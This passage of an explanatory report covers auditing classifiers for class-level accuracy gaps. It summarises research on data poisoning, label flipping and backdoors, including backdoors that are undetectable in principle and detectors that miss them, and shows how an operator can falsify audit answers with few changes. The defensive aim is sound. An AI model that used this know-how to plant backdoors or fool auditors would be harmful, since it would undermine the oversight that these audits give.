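Hooker and colleagues tested each class at the 5% level and describe no correction for multiple tests, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would show a significant change by chance. The 68 significant classes at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence of harm, as are the 58 for the mildest form of quantisation. The 170 classes at 50% pruning are much stronger evidence, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at that level. Some classes gained, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

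The images that pruning affected most were often hard for people too. Reviewers judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other images, and 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. If accuracy fell sharply on a class of clear, distinctive images, pruning would be a less convincing explanation.

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) attributes the uneven loss of accuracy across groups to differences in how sensitive each group's errors are to small changes in the weights, and describes a retraining method that largely removes the disparity. An honest operator may never have looked for this disparity. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) criticises the habit of judging pruning methods only by overall accuracy and the computation required.

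Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the inputs such as cropped photos, can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) reports that it raises average accuracy on ImageNet but can reduce accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20%. Most of the affected classes are ambiguous, often appear in the same photo as another class, or differ from another class only in fine detail. Augmentation makes the model favour one class of the pair. Many of the drops disappeared when Kirichenko and colleagues used better labels that allowed several correct answers per photo. An auditor who finds such a drop should therefore check the labels, and use the confusion matrix to see which classes the errors went to, before suspecting manipulation.

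### Rare classes in the training data

A classifier that aims for high overall accuracy will often sacrifice a rare class. Suppose a certain style of message makes up five times as large a share of phishing as of ordinary mail. If the training data contain equal numbers of both classes, a message in this style is phishing with odds of 5 to 1, and the filter learns to label it as phishing. If the data contain 7,700 ordinary messages and 300 phishing ones, the odds are

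5 × 300 / 7,700 ≈ 0.19

Only about one in six messages in this style is now phishing. The filter makes fewer mistakes by classifying them all as ordinary, so it misses every phishing message in that style, even if nobody intended this.

A model's error rate also varies more from one training run to the next for rare groups. Zhuang and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, to recognise an attribute, and men with that attribute made up only 0.8% of the data. Across training runs, the share of these men that the model missed had a standard deviation 4.6 times that of the share it missed among everyone with the attribute. The auditor therefore needs to see a larger gap in a rare class or group before suspecting tampering.

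### When the inputs change after deployment

A gap can also open in a model that nobody has changed. In the two-bank example, a larger share of careful copies alone lowered recall from 88% to 70.5%. The same drop can happen at one bank over time as scammers improve, even though the filter would still classify any earlier message the same way.

The auditor can find out whether the inputs or the filter changed by running the new phishing through a saved copy of the original filter. If the saved copy also catches only 70.5%, the change in the inputs explains the drop. If it catches 88%, the filter has changed. Without a saved copy, the auditor can run old messages through the current filter, but this won't reveal tampering aimed only at a new kind of message.

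New inputs may also increase the differences between honest models, as Ginjala and colleagues found. An auditor who measured normal variation on last year's mail could therefore underestimate it on this year's.

### Detecting an under-represented group from outside

Sometimes the mismatch exists from the start because the training data contained too few members of a group. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) presents a way to detect this with black-box access. The method relies on overfitting, the tendency of many models to do better on inputs similar to their training examples.

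The auditor first trains a "shadow" model on data with the right mix of groups, then trains a second, simple model to distinguish the audited model from the shadow model by their accuracy on batches of inputs. If the second model succeeds much more often on one group's inputs than on the other's, the audited model probably learned from a different mix. The auditor repeats the procedure many times with an honestly trained model in place of the audited one to find out how large that difference can be by chance. Juarez and colleagues set their threshold so that 10% of honest models would exceed it.

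The auditor needs data from the population the model should have learned from, as well as the learning algorithm, its settings and the size of the training set. The last requirement is flexible, since the method still worked with an eighth of the data in one face-recognition test. The method also assumes that only the groups' shares differ, and that the members of each group in the training data are typical of that group.

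The method works well when a group is missing entirely from the training data. It flagged 64% of models trained only on white faces, and 98% to 100% of models in three other tests. The detection rate falls quickly once the data include some members of the group. This table shows the results for models that predict income, alongside those of a naive audit that looks only for a gap in accuracy.

| Women in training data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Flagged by the method | Flagged by the naive audit |
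|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.0% | 78.7% | 98% | 10% |
| 10% | 78.5% | 79.8% | 80% | 0% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 80.3% | 41% | 0% |
| 30% | 76.7% | 80.3% | 24% | 0% |
| 40% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 15% | 0% |

The method also flags 10% of honest models, so the 15% in the last row is close to chance. The naive audit failed here because leaving women out barely affected accuracy for women. On the models trained only on white faces, the naive audit did better than the new method, flagging 99% of them, because leaving out other faces created a gap of six points.

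The income results also show that a group can be badly under-represented without any loss of accuracy. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that the missing data caused a gap, and the auditor can't tell from it whether someone removed the group's records or never collected them.

### The reference-model test

If the auditor can retrain the model, there is a more direct way to ask whether honest training could have produced the gap:

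1. Train *K* reference models by the operator's documented procedure, with a new seed each time. Include every later step, such as compression.
2. Run the reference models and the suspect model on the same audit set, and calculate the same gap for each.
3. Count *r*, the number of reference models with a gap at least as large as the suspect's.
4. Calculate the p-value:

*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*K* + 1)

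The formula works because a suspect model that came from the same documented procedure as the reference models is equally likely to have any rank among the *K* + 1 gaps. With 19 reference models, such a suspect has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest gap, so the test can never give a p-value below 0.05. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 reference models.

Suppose 19 reference filters have phishing recalls between 84% and 93%, and the suspect has 78%. No reference filter has a recall that low, so *p* is 1/20, or 0.05. If two of them had recalls of 78% or less, *p* would be 3/20, or 0.15.

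Testing 100 classes separately with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0005, and therefore at least 1,999 reference models. The auditor can use fewer by giving each model a single score, its worst shortfall in any class. Each shortfall is measured from that class's average across all the models, including the suspect, and divided by the class's standard deviation so that unstable classes don't dominate. Ranking the models by this score is one test, so 19 reference models are again enough to reach 0.05.

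The p-value depends only on rank, so a suspect with 10% recall gets the same 0.05 as one with 78%. The auditor should also report the size of the gap, but shouldn't use a bell curve to turn it into a tiny p-value. Pham and colleagues trained the network that lost a digit in the same way as the other 15 models, but a bell curve fitted to those 15 would make its failure look almost impossible. The rank test gives a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06.

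### Where the test can fail

Cost is the most obvious obstacle, though it varies enormously. Hays and colleagues estimate that their small models cost about $0.00004 each to train, so 1,999 of them would cost eight cents. Ganesh and colleagues estimate that training a language model of GPT-3's quality cost about $450,000 in 2023, so 19 would cost more than $8 million.

Ganesh and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved late in a single training run in place of separate runs. In their experiment, the gaps across 200 such checkpoints had almost the same distribution as the gaps across 200 separate runs. Estimating a gap's normal variation this way takes little compute, but they tested it on small networks. Checkpoints from one run also share most of their training history, so the auditor shouldn't treat them as independent models in the formula.

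Undocumented steps can make an honestly produced model look manipulated. If the operator pruned half of the suspect model's weights but forgot to record it, the auditor would compare it with unpruned reference models, which would have smaller gaps in many classes. Documentation is often incomplete. Pham and colleagues had to leave some published networks out of their study because the earlier papers didn't give enough detail to repeat the training. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the suspect model wasn't produced as documented, and the auditor needs the training records to find out what was different.

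The operator's choice of which model to deploy can also affect the gap. An operator could train 100 models honestly and deploy the one that does worst on a chosen class. Nothing in that model's training would look unusual, but its gap would be larger than those of all 19 new reference models about 84% of the time (100/119). An operator who picked the model with the best overall accuracy could also get an unusual gap by accident, so the reference procedure should include the same selection step.

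The most serious weakness is that the reference data may be poisoned. If someone relabelled phishing messages as ordinary mail in the stored training set, every reference model would learn the same mistake, so the suspect's gap would look normal and the p-value would be high. The same problem arises if the suspect and the reference models all start from the same downloaded model that someone had altered. The auditor can train another set of reference models on independently collected data, but those models may differ from the suspect just because their data come from a different source.

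## What do known attacks do to class-level performance?

Honest training can weaken one class by accident, but some attacks weaken a class far more, and others do no measurable damage on an ordinary audit set. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) reports both outcomes from one experiment.

### Replacing or adding training examples

In a hypothetical case, a delivery drone drops a parcel on a person. The drone's image classifier links each class to an action, and a picture of a landing pad should make the drone release the parcel. Investigators want to know whether someone retrained the classifier so that a picture of the victim would make the drone release the parcel too.

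Schneider and Breitinger used randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes to stand in for the landing pad and the victim, and trained 30 networks in each of three conditions. In the first, nobody tampered with the data. In the second, the attacker's images replaced the normal training images for the class that triggers the parcel's release. In the third, the attacker's images were added to the normal ones.

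| Condition | Error over all classes | Error on normal release images | Error on the attacker's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Images replaced | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Images added | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The figures in the last column only make sense as error rates, the share of the attacker's images that failed to trigger a release. The accompanying text describes them that way, although the paper's notation suggests the share that succeeded. The untampered networks released the parcel for 1% of the attacker's images. After either kind of tampering, they released it for roughly 60%.

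With 97 classes, the replacement raised overall error by about 0.006, which is less than the normal variation between networks. A class-by-class test would still detect it immediately. A milder attack would be harder to detect, because the release class differed from network to network and its normal error had a standard deviation of 0.18. An auditor who found an error of 0.60 in a class would need to know how hard that class usually is.

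Adding images left the class's error at 0.42, so a screen would find nothing. The classifier misbehaved only on a kind of image that the audit set didn't contain.

### Searching for the hidden inputs

Schneider and Breitinger then tried to find the images that triggered a release when they shouldn't. They gave each network three unlabelled sets of images: one resembling the normal release images, one resembling the attacker's images, and one unrelated to either.

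They first ranked the 97 classes by how often the network chose them for each set. The release class had a median rank of 2 for the set like the normal images, 4 for the set like the attacker's and 12 for the unrelated set. It should have ranked near the middle for the unrelated set, at about 49, but it ranked higher because the networks had learned two kinds of object for that class, from more examples than for any other. Ranking therefore helps to discard unrelated images but doesn't separate the attacker's kind of image from the normal kind.

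Schneider and Breitinger then looked inside the network. They counted a neuron as active for a set if its average output on that set was more than one standard deviation above its average on the training data. The set resembling the normal images shared an average of 1.03 active neurons with the public release images. The set resembling the attacker's images shared 0.03, and the unrelated set shared none. This measure separates normal images from the attacker's but can't separate the attacker's from unrelated ones, so an investigator needs both steps. The results were similar when the researchers could see only whether values in the network's memory were zero and roughly which layer each value came from.

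One shared neuron is weak evidence for an accusation, and the networks were already wrong on 44% of images. The experiment also guaranteed that one of the three sets resembled the attacker's images. Investigators of a real incident could supply pictures of the victim, but an auditor doing a routine check wouldn't know which images to collect.

### Relabelling one class

Attackers can also change the labels without changing the inputs. This is easy in federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own devices and send only their weight changes to a server. The server averages the changes but has no access to the data.

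*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) simulated 50 participants, 10% of whom labelled all their examples of one class as another. It tested six pairs of classes from two image collections, including dogs labelled as cats and coats labelled as shirts. Recall for the attacked class fell by 2 to 10 points. Recall for the class that received the false labels rose by up to 3 points, and the combined change for the other eight classes never exceeded 0.34 points.

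These are averages over ten runs, and a screen of a single model could easily miss the smaller drops. Recall for dogs fell by about 6 points from its normal 69%. An auditor who tested ten classes with a Bonferroni correction, using a fresh sample of 1,000 images per class before and after, would flag that drop only about half the time.

With 40% of participants malicious, the model recognised no dogs, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs made up a tenth of the test images, so losing every correct dog prediction should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. Gains in other classes must have offset about 3 points of that, probably because a model that labels every dog a cat also recognises more cats. An auditor should therefore look for a fall in one class paired with a rise in another, although a shifted decision threshold would produce the same pattern.

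An attack can do more damage to two classes that the model rarely confuses than to two that it often confuses. Without an attack, the model mistook only 16 airplanes for birds, compared with 200 dogs for cats, but relabelling airplanes as birds was often more damaging than relabelling dogs as cats. This could help an auditor, because non-malicious causes of class-level damage, such as pruning and data augmentation, tend to affect classes that are hard to tell apart. A sudden rise in confusion between two dissimilar classes is harder to explain as an ordinary error.

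The damage also depended on when the malicious participants took part. If they stopped after 75 of the 200 training rounds, the model recovered. If they were active later, recall for the attacked class changed with the number of them in each round. When at least one malicious participant joined the last round, final recall for the attacked classes was about 12 points lower on one image dataset and 24 points lower on the other than when none did. An auditor with saved checkpoints and a list of each round's participants could look for that pattern, which would reveal much more about the cause than the final gap alone.

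### 48 trucks labelled as cars

Dahme reports a much larger effect from changing a few labels. The classifier identified vehicles from sound recordings at road junctions in Melbourne. After Dahme changed the labels of 48 trucks, about 0.5% of the dataset, to "car", the classifier labelled 95.7% of test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

These figures should be read with caution. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings, so a classifier that labelled everything as a car would be 84.4% accurate. If the untampered classifier recognised every car, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. Dahme doesn't give the untampered classifier's recall for trucks. If it had been high, the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by up to 2.6 points, unless performance on other classes improved.

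The dataset also contained few trucks. There were about 182 in the training data, so changing 48 labels affected about a quarter of them, and the reported percentages are consistent with only 39 in the test set. Dahme reports changing 192 truck labels in the strongest version of the attack, more than the training data contained. Each version was run with three seeds. The experiment shows that a weak classifier can lose a rare class without any change in accuracy, but it doesn't establish that changing half a percent of labels would do the same to a better one.

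### Damaging a group

Poisoning can reduce accuracy on a group of similar images as much as on a whole class. Jagielski and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 images into 100 such groups and attacked them one at a time. With 126 poisoned images in the training set, accuracy on the worst-affected group fell by 74 percentage points. The five worst-affected groups lost an average of 62 points, while accuracy on all other images fell by about 1.3 points.

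Results for other kinds of data were usually milder. This table shows the average for the five worst-affected groups when the number of poisoned examples equalled the group's size.

| Task | Fall in accuracy for the group | Fall in accuracy for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying objects in photos | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Classifying faces by gender | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Classifying film reviews as positive or negative | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

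These averages overstate the effect on a typical group, but an attacker can choose a vulnerable one.

The attacks lowered accuracy for some demographic groups. In a model that predicts income, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In a face classifier, accuracy for people over 60 in a category that included Latino and Middle Eastern faces fell from 100% to 60%. That drop was exactly 40 points at all three attack strengths, which suggests that the test set contained only a few such people.

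Attacks on groups found by clustering similar records generally did more damage than attacks on groups defined by age, race or education. On the income data, the five worst-affected groups lost an average of 37 points in the clustering attacks and 20 points in the demographic ones. An auditor who compares only demographic groups could therefore miss the worst damage. Clustering the audit set might reveal it, although the auditor's clusters may not match the attacker's.

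Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on automatic defences. Suppose the training data contain *n* examples from *k* separate groups, and the learning algorithm labels each group using only that group's examples. Then some attack with at most *n*/*k* poisoned examples will change the resulting model more than half the time, because the smallest group has at most *n*/*k* members. The poisoned examples can therefore match or outnumber the clean ones, and the algorithm cannot distinguish them.

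The theorem doesn't apply to an auditor with independently labelled examples of the group, because those labels show which version is correct. It also doesn't describe every real model, since none of the attacked groups fell to zero accuracy. But automatic filters still performed poorly. In one test on faces, a filter removed about a quarter of the data, including all the poisoned examples and many clean ones. The damage to the group shrank only from 22 to 19 points, and accuracy for everyone else fell by 3.8 points.

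### Widening the gap between men and women

*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) presents a poisoning attack designed to make a classifier treat two groups as differently as possible. Chan and Tong tested it on data about credit, drug use and reoffending, with four types of model for each. The attack raised the equalized odds difference between men and women (the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate) by 16 to 83 points.

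The attack was far from stealthy at that strength. Chan and Tong added as many poisoned records as there were real ones, and overall accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points. Such a loss is hard to avoid when the gap nears its maximum, because the classifier then ignores almost everything except sex. In their data on reoffending, a classifier that predicted one outcome for all men and the other for all women would be right only about half the time.

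One of the older attacks tested for comparison widened the equalized odds difference of a logistic regression model of reoffending by 34 points while lowering its accuracy by only 0.3 points. The same attack had little effect on some other models and narrowed the gap on a few. An operator who monitored only accuracy would notice most of the strongest attacks but miss this one, while comparing error rates by sex would reveal both kinds of attack.

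### Using class-level reports to find the attackers

Class-level performance can also help identify who poisoned a model. In federated learning, the server can ask each participant how well the shared model predicts the labels on their own data. Someone who has labelled dogs as cats will report poor accuracy, because the model still classifies most of those images as dogs.

An honest participant may report poor accuracy too, if their data contain many examples of difficult classes. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, correct for this by standardisation. Each participant reports the number of examples and correct predictions for every class. The server combines the reports to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, then calculates

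residual = reported accuracy − (*p*₁*A*₁ + *p*₂*A*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*A*ₖ)

Here *p* is a class's share of the participant's data, and *A* is the model's estimated accuracy on that class. Suppose the model recognises 80% of trucks and 50% of cats. A participant with 90% cats and 10% trucks should report an accuracy of 53%, while one with the opposite mix should report 77%. If both report 52%, only the second looks suspicious.

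Rahman and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants. When the participants had very different mixes of classes and none were malicious, a defence based on unadjusted accuracy wrongly excluded 18.3 participants on average, while the adjusted version excluded none. When eight participants swapped labels and the mixes differed moderately, the full system found all eight in every run without excluding any honest ones. The final model was 72.0% accurate, compared with 44.2% without a defence.

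Malicious participants can also lie by reporting the model's accuracy on the original labels. When they did this and participants' mixes differed moderately, checking the adjusted reports alone identified only 62% of them. The full system still identified all of them because it also checks whether each participant's weight changes point in the same direction as everyone else's.

When participants had very different mixes of classes, however, the method found only 1 of 24 lying attackers over three runs. A few attackers may then hold most of a class's examples, so their own reports determine the accuracy the server expects for that class. Honest participants' weight changes also vary so much that the attackers' changes don't stand out. Attackers still ranked somewhat below honest participants on the unadjusted reports, but the adjustment that protected honest participants removed most of that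 difference.

### Why backdoors leave no gap on ordinary data

A backdoor changes the classifier's behaviour only when an input carries the trigger. Write *q* for the share of a class's test inputs that happen to carry it. Then

fall in recall = *q* × (recall without the trigger − recall with it)

If one phishing message in 10,000 carries the trigger and the filter misses every such message, recall falls by less than 0.01 percentage points. If no message in the audit set carries the trigger, measured recall doesn't fall, and a larger sample that also lacks the trigger won't reveal the attack.

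A backdoor's effect can also depend on which group an input belongs to. Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) tested this in *BadFair* on toxic-comment classifiers, with comments on Jewish topics as the target group. This table compares one model's results before and after the attack.

| | Overall accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered model, ordinary comments | 89.3% | 2.67 points |
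| Backdoored model, ordinary comments | 88.4% | 3.15 points |
| Backdoored model, comments with the trigger | – | 45.5 points |

With the trigger present, the model gave the attacker's chosen label, "non-toxic", to 91.1% of comments in the target group and 21.8% of other comments. On comments without the trigger, the performance gap grew by only about half a point. Detecting a half-point fall in one group's accuracy would take about 61,000 comments on each side of the comparison, and retraining without any manipulation could easily cause a change that small.

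Xue and colleagues also ran the group attack of Jagielski and colleagues on the same data. It left a gap of 75.8 points on ordinary comments and cut overall accuracy to 71.2%, so almost any audit would have caught it.

Planting a backdoor can still visibly reduce performance on a class if the class is rare. Dahme added a trigger to the 48 relabelled truck recordings, and the classifier then labelled 94.9% of trucks as cars, whether or not they carried the trigger, because too few correctly labelled trucks remained for it to learn the class. Dahme says that a confusion matrix won't detect a backdoor, which is generally true, but it would have detected this one.

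### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found even with better tests. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing the last few digits of the amount.

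Their first result covers any classifier and an auditor with black-box access. It assumes the existence of secure digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier changes its answer only for inputs that contain a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient test can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Any confusion matrix that the auditor could realistically compute would therefore be the same for both classifiers.

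Unlike the first result, the second holds even against an auditor who can read the weights, but only for certain simple models. One type uses random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through randomly chosen functions and learns how to combine the outputs. The attacker runs the honest algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an auditor with the weights, the training data and those random numbers can't efficiently distinguish the resulting model from an honest one. This assumes that there is no efficient solution to Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that involves finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. A similar result holds for random networks with one hidden layer, assuming that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

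Reference models wouldn't help against the second kind of backdoor, because the tampered model looks like one that was trained honestly. But the proof doesn't cover large networks trained in the usual way, and it shows only that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has used them.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. The client could supply the random numbers used in training and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the training correctly. This works when the company provides only computing power, but it is much harder when the client also needs the company's expertise to design the training. The client could also add random noise to each input and average the classifier's answers, which can disrupt the trigger. However, the client must know how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows about the noise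 can design a trigger that survives it. Further training is less promising because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

### Backdoor detection in 2025 and 2026

Detectors can work well on the attacks they were designed for and still miss others. Xue and colleagues tested two detectors on sets of 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. The detectors classified between 94% and 99% of the models correctly for two older kinds of backdoor, but only 54% and 58% for the group-specific backdoor, which is hardly better than guessing. One detector found 6 of the 50 models with the group-specific backdoor, and the other found 9.

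When Xue and colleagues modified one detector to search for triggers group by group, it classified 70% of models correctly. That test used only 20 models, and guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time. Using the modified detector also requires knowing which attribute defines the groups.

*SoK* (2025), a review of the field, found that most researchers had tested their defences only on outdated attacks in which the attacker controls the training labels, and almost never on attackers who knew about the defence. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet, a harder benchmark than the small image collections common in this research. The review also tested 15 defences against five attacks, and the defences performed substantially worse on harder data and against stealthier attacks that adapt to the defence. A detector's failure to find a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that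 the model has none.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through false labels can't protect it with a secret key. The attacker's training procedure must learn the rule for recognising a trigger from labelled examples, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn this way. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule.

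Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the secret was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was hard.

Kaneko's proof doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the model directly or with the random numbers used in training. It also doesn't help an auditor detect a backdoor, because the defender in the proof already has inputs labelled by whether they carry the trigger. Such inputs might come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from the investigation of an incident, but an auditor with only an ordinary audit set doesn't have them.

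### What each attack leaves for an auditor to find

This table summarises the gap that each type of attack left, or would leave, on data without a trigger.

| Attack | Gap on ordinary test data | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a class's training examples | Very large: error rose from 0.40 to 0.99 | Recall for each class |
| Adding malicious examples to a class | Almost none: error was 0.42 instead of 0.40 | Inputs like the attacker's, combined with a check of the network's internals |
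| Relabelling one class | From a few points to total loss of the class | A confusion matrix compared with reference models, or participants' reports and weight changes in federated learning |
| Poisoning a group | Up to 74 points for the group, usually 1 to 3 points for everyone else | Recall or accuracy for each group, including groups without a name |
| Poisoning to widen a gap between groups | 16 to 83 points in the strongest attack | Error rates by group, and often overall accuracy |
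| Group-specific backdoor | About half a point | Inputs that carry the trigger, from both groups |
| Backdoor planted with false labels in a rare class | Can be as large as from relabelling alone | A confusion matrix |
| Cryptographic backdoor | None that an efficient test can find | The secret key or an input with a working trigger, or proof that the training departed from the agreed procedure |

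## Can an operator hide a gap from the auditor?

In 2024, Japanese regulators were looking for scams on Facebook and Instagram by searching keywords in the Ad Library, a public tool that the platforms' owner, Meta, had built for transparency. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Internal documents described the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, the staff went four days in a row without finding a scam ad. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

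Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading. He said Meta also removed them from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

Stone has a point, because Meta deleted real scams and didn't falsify any search results. But the regulators wanted to know how many scams got past Meta's defences. Meta uses software to judge which advertisers are frauds, and an earlier article in the series, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reported that it banned an advertiser only when the software was at least 95% certain. Once the staff had deleted whatever the expected keywords turned up, searches for those keywords were no longer a fair sample, and the regulators could learn little from them about the rest of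 the platform. A random sample of the ads that users saw would have been a better test. The fall in user reports depends less on the searches, but it is Meta's own figure and covers the whole world.

If an auditor tests a classifier through the operator's own interface, the operator may be able to recognise the auditor's inputs and send back answers that ordinary users would never get. The auditor's confusion matrix would then be based on those answers rather than the ones users receive, and a screen could miss a large performance gap.

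### How few answers have to change

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answers an operator would have to falsify to hide a demographic parity gap. The calculation assumes that the operator knows the audit set and can falsify any answer without changing the model.

Suppose an auditor tests a loan classifier on 200 men and 200 women and allows a gap of up to 10 points. The classifier approves 72 men (36%) and 50 women (25%), so it should fail with a gap of 11 points. But each rejected woman the operator reports as approved raises the women's rate by half a point. If the operator changes two answers, the gap falls to 10 points and the classifier passes.

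In general, the minimum is

changes needed = (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 0.01 × 200 = 2. No operator could manage with fewer, because one changed answer can't move the gap by more than 1 divided by the size of the smaller group. Unequal groups make falsification easier. With 40 women and 360 men, one changed answer moves the women's rate by 2.5 points, so a single change is enough.

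A bigger audit set doesn't make the falsification easier to notice. With 40,000 people divided equally, the operator would have to change 200 answers, which is still 0.5% of them. Large gaps are harder to hide. If the true gap were 30 points, the operator would have to change 40 of the 400 answers, or 10%.

### Check questions

To catch false answers, the auditor can plant check questions, which are inputs whose answers the auditor already knows. If the operator changes the answer to one of them, the auditor will notice. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of this as

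chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

where *k* is the number of check questions, *m* is the number of changed answers and *n* is the size of the audit set. The factor *q* is the probability that the operator can't tell a check question from the others.

Check questions protect well against an operator who hides a large gap, but poorly against one who is just over the limit. With 50 perfectly disguised check questions, *q* is 1, and the chance of catching the two changes in the loan example is 1 − (1 − 2/400)⁵⁰, or about 22%. This formula treats each question as an independent draw; an exact count for 50 different questions among the 400 gives 23.5%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to know 311 of the 400 answers in advance, and would then have little reason to ask the operator. If the operator changed 40 answers instead of two, the same 50 questions would have a 99.5% chance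 of detecting it.

Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers from crowdsourced labels or from the operator's public service. Crowdsourced labels give the correct answers, which even a classifier that hasn't been manipulated will sometimes get wrong, so a mismatch may be an ordinary error. If the auditor instead collected the classifier's own answers earlier as an ordinary customer, a mismatch shows that the operator treated the auditor differently or that the classifier has changed since.

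The customer answers and the official ones could differ for an innocent reason, such as an update to the classifier between the two collections. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. An auditor should therefore collect both sets of answers at nearly the same time.

### Hiding which answers count

Falsification is cheap because the operator knows which answers the auditor will use. Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol that conceals this:

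1. The operator and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of inputs.
2. The operator labels all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a cryptographic fingerprint that commits the operator to those answers.
3. The auditor draws a random sample and fetches only those answers, using private information retrieval.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample.

Private information retrieval lets someone get one entry from a database without revealing which one. The auditor sends an encrypted list that has a 1 in the position of the wanted entry and 0 everywhere else. The operator multiplies the database by the list without decrypting the list, and the auditor decrypts the result to get the entry. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to an operator who worries about trade secrets.

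The operator now has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set. Reducing the gap there to exactly the tolerance isn't enough, because a random sample will show a larger gap about half the time. Godinot and colleagues show that the operator can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by making this many changes:

(true gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*₀)) × *N*₀

Here *n*₀ is the size of the smaller group in the sample and *N*₀ is its size in the candidate set. The proof shows that this number of changes is sufficient, but not that an operator who makes fewer would fail.

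They tested the protocol on three datasets, with audit samples half the size of the candidate set and an operator who wanted to hide half of the gap. This table shows the results for 50 check questions, with detection rates for a *q* of 0.8.

| Data and groups | Changes in an ordinary audit | Changes under the protocol | Caught in an ordinary audit | Caught under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
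| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by sex | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card default, by sex | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol roughly doubled the share of answers that the operator had to change. The increase comes from the safety margin against an unlucky sample. The larger candidate set doesn't explain it by itself, because doubling the set also doubles the number of changes, which leaves the share the same.

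The table probably overstates that improvement. In all seven settings that Godinot and colleagues tested, the margin in the formula was larger than the tolerance, so no operator could have satisfied the formula. They instead counted the changes needed to remove the gap completely. An operator willing to risk failing the audit could make fewer changes. For COMPAS by race, a rough calculation with ordinary standard errors suggests that about 94 changes would give an 80% chance of passing, and that 50 check questions would catch those changes about 75% of the time, only a little better than the 68% in an ordinary audit.

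The cryptography takes little time or bandwidth. Fetching one answer from a 128 KiB database, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took 1.1 milliseconds and about 8 KiB of traffic. With an 8 GiB database, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These figures leave out the initial setup and the work of labelling the extra inputs.

A dishonest operator can still label the entire candidate set with a fairer model than the one its customers use. The digest proves only that the operator didn't change the answers later. The auditor still needs answers from the live service to compare with these labels and detect the substitution.

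### What the auditor's own labels can reveal

Closing a demographic parity gap often means giving some people the wrong answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) uses these errors to detect falsified audits. The auditor collects labelled data independently, counts how many of the operator's reported answers disagree with the labels, and flags the operator if the error rate is higher than an honest operator's model should have.

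The auditor must keep the labels private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if an operator knows exactly which sets of answers the auditor would accept as honest, it can pick one with no gap whenever one exists. A public benchmark therefore offers little protection against a dishonest operator.

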